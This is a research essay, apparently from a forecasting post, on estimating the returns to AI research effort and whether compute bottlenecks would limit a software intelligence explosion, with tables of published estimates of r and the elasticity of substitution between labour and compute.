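AI researchers use compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If this compute helps researchers find better algorithms, it should be counted in I.

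*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that the training efficiency of language models grew at a continuous annual rate of 1.1 (threefold a year). It also reports that from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 (2.3-fold a year) and its compute spending at 1.3 (3.7-fold a year).

To combine the two inputs, they weight each by its share of the research budget, because a company that spends well will buy each input until another dollar spent on either adds the same amount of progress. Compute's share is about 0.67, so the combined input grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15.

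| What counts as input | Growth of efficiency | Growth of input | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1.1 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Researchers and compute | 1.1 | 1.15 | 0.96 |

Counting compute as a research input lowers r from above the threshold to 0.96, just below it. That is still too high for a world with fixed chips, because only the labour part of the input could then grow. If a 1% rise in labour raises research input by 0.33%, the relevant figure is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32, which is a quarter of the estimate based on researchers alone.

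The break around 2010 makes this error larger. Suppose the true r, with compute included at a weight of two-thirds, was 1 before and after the break, and the number of researchers doubled every two years throughout. Suppose also that compute for experiments grew as fast as training compute.

| | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of compute per year | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Doublings of researchers per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
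| Resulting doublings of efficiency per year | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| r from researchers alone | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| r from researchers and compute | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Someone who counted only researchers would conclude that returns had nearly tripled, even though the difficulty of research had not changed. The efficiency rates in the table are close to the 0.5 and 1.5 doublings a year used above to divide up the surge. Faster compute growth could therefore produce an acceleration of that size in algorithmic progress even if returns stayed constant. This is only a consistency check, because the early rate and the growth in researchers are both assumptions.

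### Published estimates and the years they cover

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. They measured input by the number of people who had published papers on the subject, except for the chess program Stockfish, where they used the number of tests its developers ran. Eth and Davidson raised these estimates to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training run, then lowered them because hardware would be fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts both staff and compute for experiments, and finds that each grew about threefold a year, as fast as efficiency.

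| Source | Subject | Years | Input | r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | image recognition | 2012 to 2022 | authors | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Erdil and colleagues | reinforcement learning, data needed | 2015 to 2019 | authors | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish | 2013 to 2024 | tests run | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Erdil and colleagues | satisfiability programs | 1997 to 2018 | authors | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
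| Erdil and colleagues | linear programming | 1998 to 2018 | authors | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | mixed | mostly researchers | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | inputs 2022 to 2025 | staff and compute | 0.96, or 0.32 with fixed compute |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | language models | efficiency 2012 to 2023, inputs since 2022 | staff and compute | about 1 |

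Most of the estimates above 1 leave out compute, but the one for image recognition can be roughly corrected. Efficiency doubled every nine months, and the published r of 1.45, the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in the number of authors, implies that the number of authors grew 1.9-fold a year. Training compute for vision models doubled every six months. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, r falls to about 0.8. University groups probably spent a smaller share of their money on compute than OpenAI does, but even with a weight of one-third, r is only about 1.04.

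For Stockfish, the choice of method affects r at least as much as the choice of input. Fitting the whole equation to 255 data points, which Erdil and colleagues consider more reliable, gives an r below 1. Since tests use compute, that result appears to support the same point, but dividing the growth rates (55% a year for efficiency, 23% for tests) gives 2.4.

Other errors lower the estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including those inputs would lower input growth and raise r. The last two rows of the table also combine efficiency estimates with input growth from a different period. If inputs grew more slowly before 2022 than they have since, r for the earlier years was higher than the table suggests.

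None of these estimates can show whether r changed at the break. The data on image recognition, reinforcement learning, Stockfish and OpenAI all begin in 2012 or later. The data on satisfiability and linear programming start earlier, but they give one average rate for two decades, and neither field depends much on deep learning. Eth and Davidson also roughly estimate an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, by comparing efficiency gains of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees between 1970 and 2014. They advise particular caution with this estimate.

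#### Using both sides of the break

Data from before 2010 would be valuable because the break changed the growth of compute relative to the growth of research staff. When the two inputs grow at fixed rates, nobody can tell which of them produced the progress. With two periods, there are two equations of the form

g_A = a × g_K + b × g_L

where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of compute and researchers. Two equations are enough to find both a and b. The second coefficient, b, is the return to adding researchers while compute stays fixed, so it is the number that forecasters of a software explosion need.

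Under the rates assumed above, compute growth rose from 0.6 to 2.1 doublings a year and algorithmic progress from 0.5 to 1.5. If the number of researchers doubled every two years throughout, a is 0.67 and b is 0.2. If algorithmic progress rose only to 0.75 doublings a year, as the image-network experiments suggest, b is 0.8. If the number of researchers also doubled only every four years, b is 1.6. So b can be above or below 1, depending on the early rate of algorithmic progress and on the number of researchers, which nobody has measured well for those decades. The switch to deep learning also complicates the comparison, because it may have raised efficiency in a way that neither compute nor the number of researchers explains.

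### Whether researchers can work around a compute limit

The calculation with fixed compute assumes that labour can always replace compute to some extent, at a constant rate of exchange in percentage terms. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well one input can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that it changes the condition for an explosion:

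| σ | Relation between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | labour can replace compute | r > 1 |
| 1 | the case used above | (1 − compute's weight) × r > 1 |
| below 1 | research needs both | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If it held, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion.

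When σ is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on the speed of research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 post by Davidson with nearly the same title, considers a σ of about 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. The equation gives about the same figure, 2⁵ or 32, if labour and compute start with equal weights. Automation would still matter under such a ceiling, because a 30-fold speed-up would be enormous.

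#### What the spending of four companies shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should use more compute per employee, and σ measures the size of that shift. A company that quadruples its compute per employee when the relative price of compute halves has a σ of 2.

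Their first estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour seemed to replace compute easily. They then measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its research compute, dividing research compute by the compute of the company's training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

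The fast growth of training compute explains why the two answers are so far apart. A unit of compute became cheaper, but frontier runs grew faster than its price fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The companies also spent a growing share of their money on compute. They were either buying much more compute because it had become cheaper, or paying more for it because they couldn't do without it. If training compute had kept growing only as fast as hardware improved, the cost of a near-frontier experiment would have stayed roughly flat, and the two answers would be closer.

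Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that companies spent three to nine times as much on other research as on the final runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant. But assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate depends entirely on headcounts and prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

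#### The case for a bottleneck

People who expect compute to limit progress can cite *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, where Josephson argues that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. If so, even a million AI researchers with excellent ideas might not have enough compute to learn which ones work.

Fast compute growth may also have kept better algorithms easy to find. Eth and Davidson, who think an intelligence explosion is plausible, note that each increase in hardware scale let researchers look for algorithms that nobody could try before. With fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, where the easy discoveries may soon run out.

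Better algorithms might not help without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, improving the algorithms further has no effect until T grows. Real algorithms are unlikely to depend on scale this strictly, but the transformer's advantage over older networks does grow with compute.

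#### The case for workarounds

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm needs a tenth of the compute to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run ten times as many experiments with such models on the same chips. This helps less if useful experiments have to use models near the frontier, because researchers will use the same efficiency gain to make frontier models more capable.

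Small experiments can also replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson add that abundant AI labour could find bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each experiment as soon as its result is clear. AI researchers could also focus on work that needs little compute, such as better prompts and software that lets a model use tools.

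The history since 2012 somewhat supports this side. Compute per researcher has risen by several orders of magnitude, and progress has not stalled. If research needed compute and labour in strictly fixed proportions, a shortage of people should have stopped the extra compute from helping long ago. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, since the number of those per researcher may not have risen at all.

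The dispute therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow with frontier models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier models, and that it is unclear whether they must. Other models leave this question out. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, hold compute for experiments constant and let AI labour grow with the software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly excludes limits on experimental compute.

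Experiments could provide better evidence than more statistical analysis of the same few companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a cheaper option, a survey asking research managers how much faster they could work with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

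#### What r means for the feedback loop in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses its r of about 1 to check whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if

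r × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per index point) > 1

so with r at 1, each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025. That is 9% per point and probably an overestimate, so the loop appears to fall short.

The conclusion is sensitive to r. If each point adds 9%, an r of about 1.8 would be enough, which is within the range Eth and Davidson considered before allowing for fixed hardware. If r is 0.96, the value that comes from counting compute, each point would have to add about 16%.
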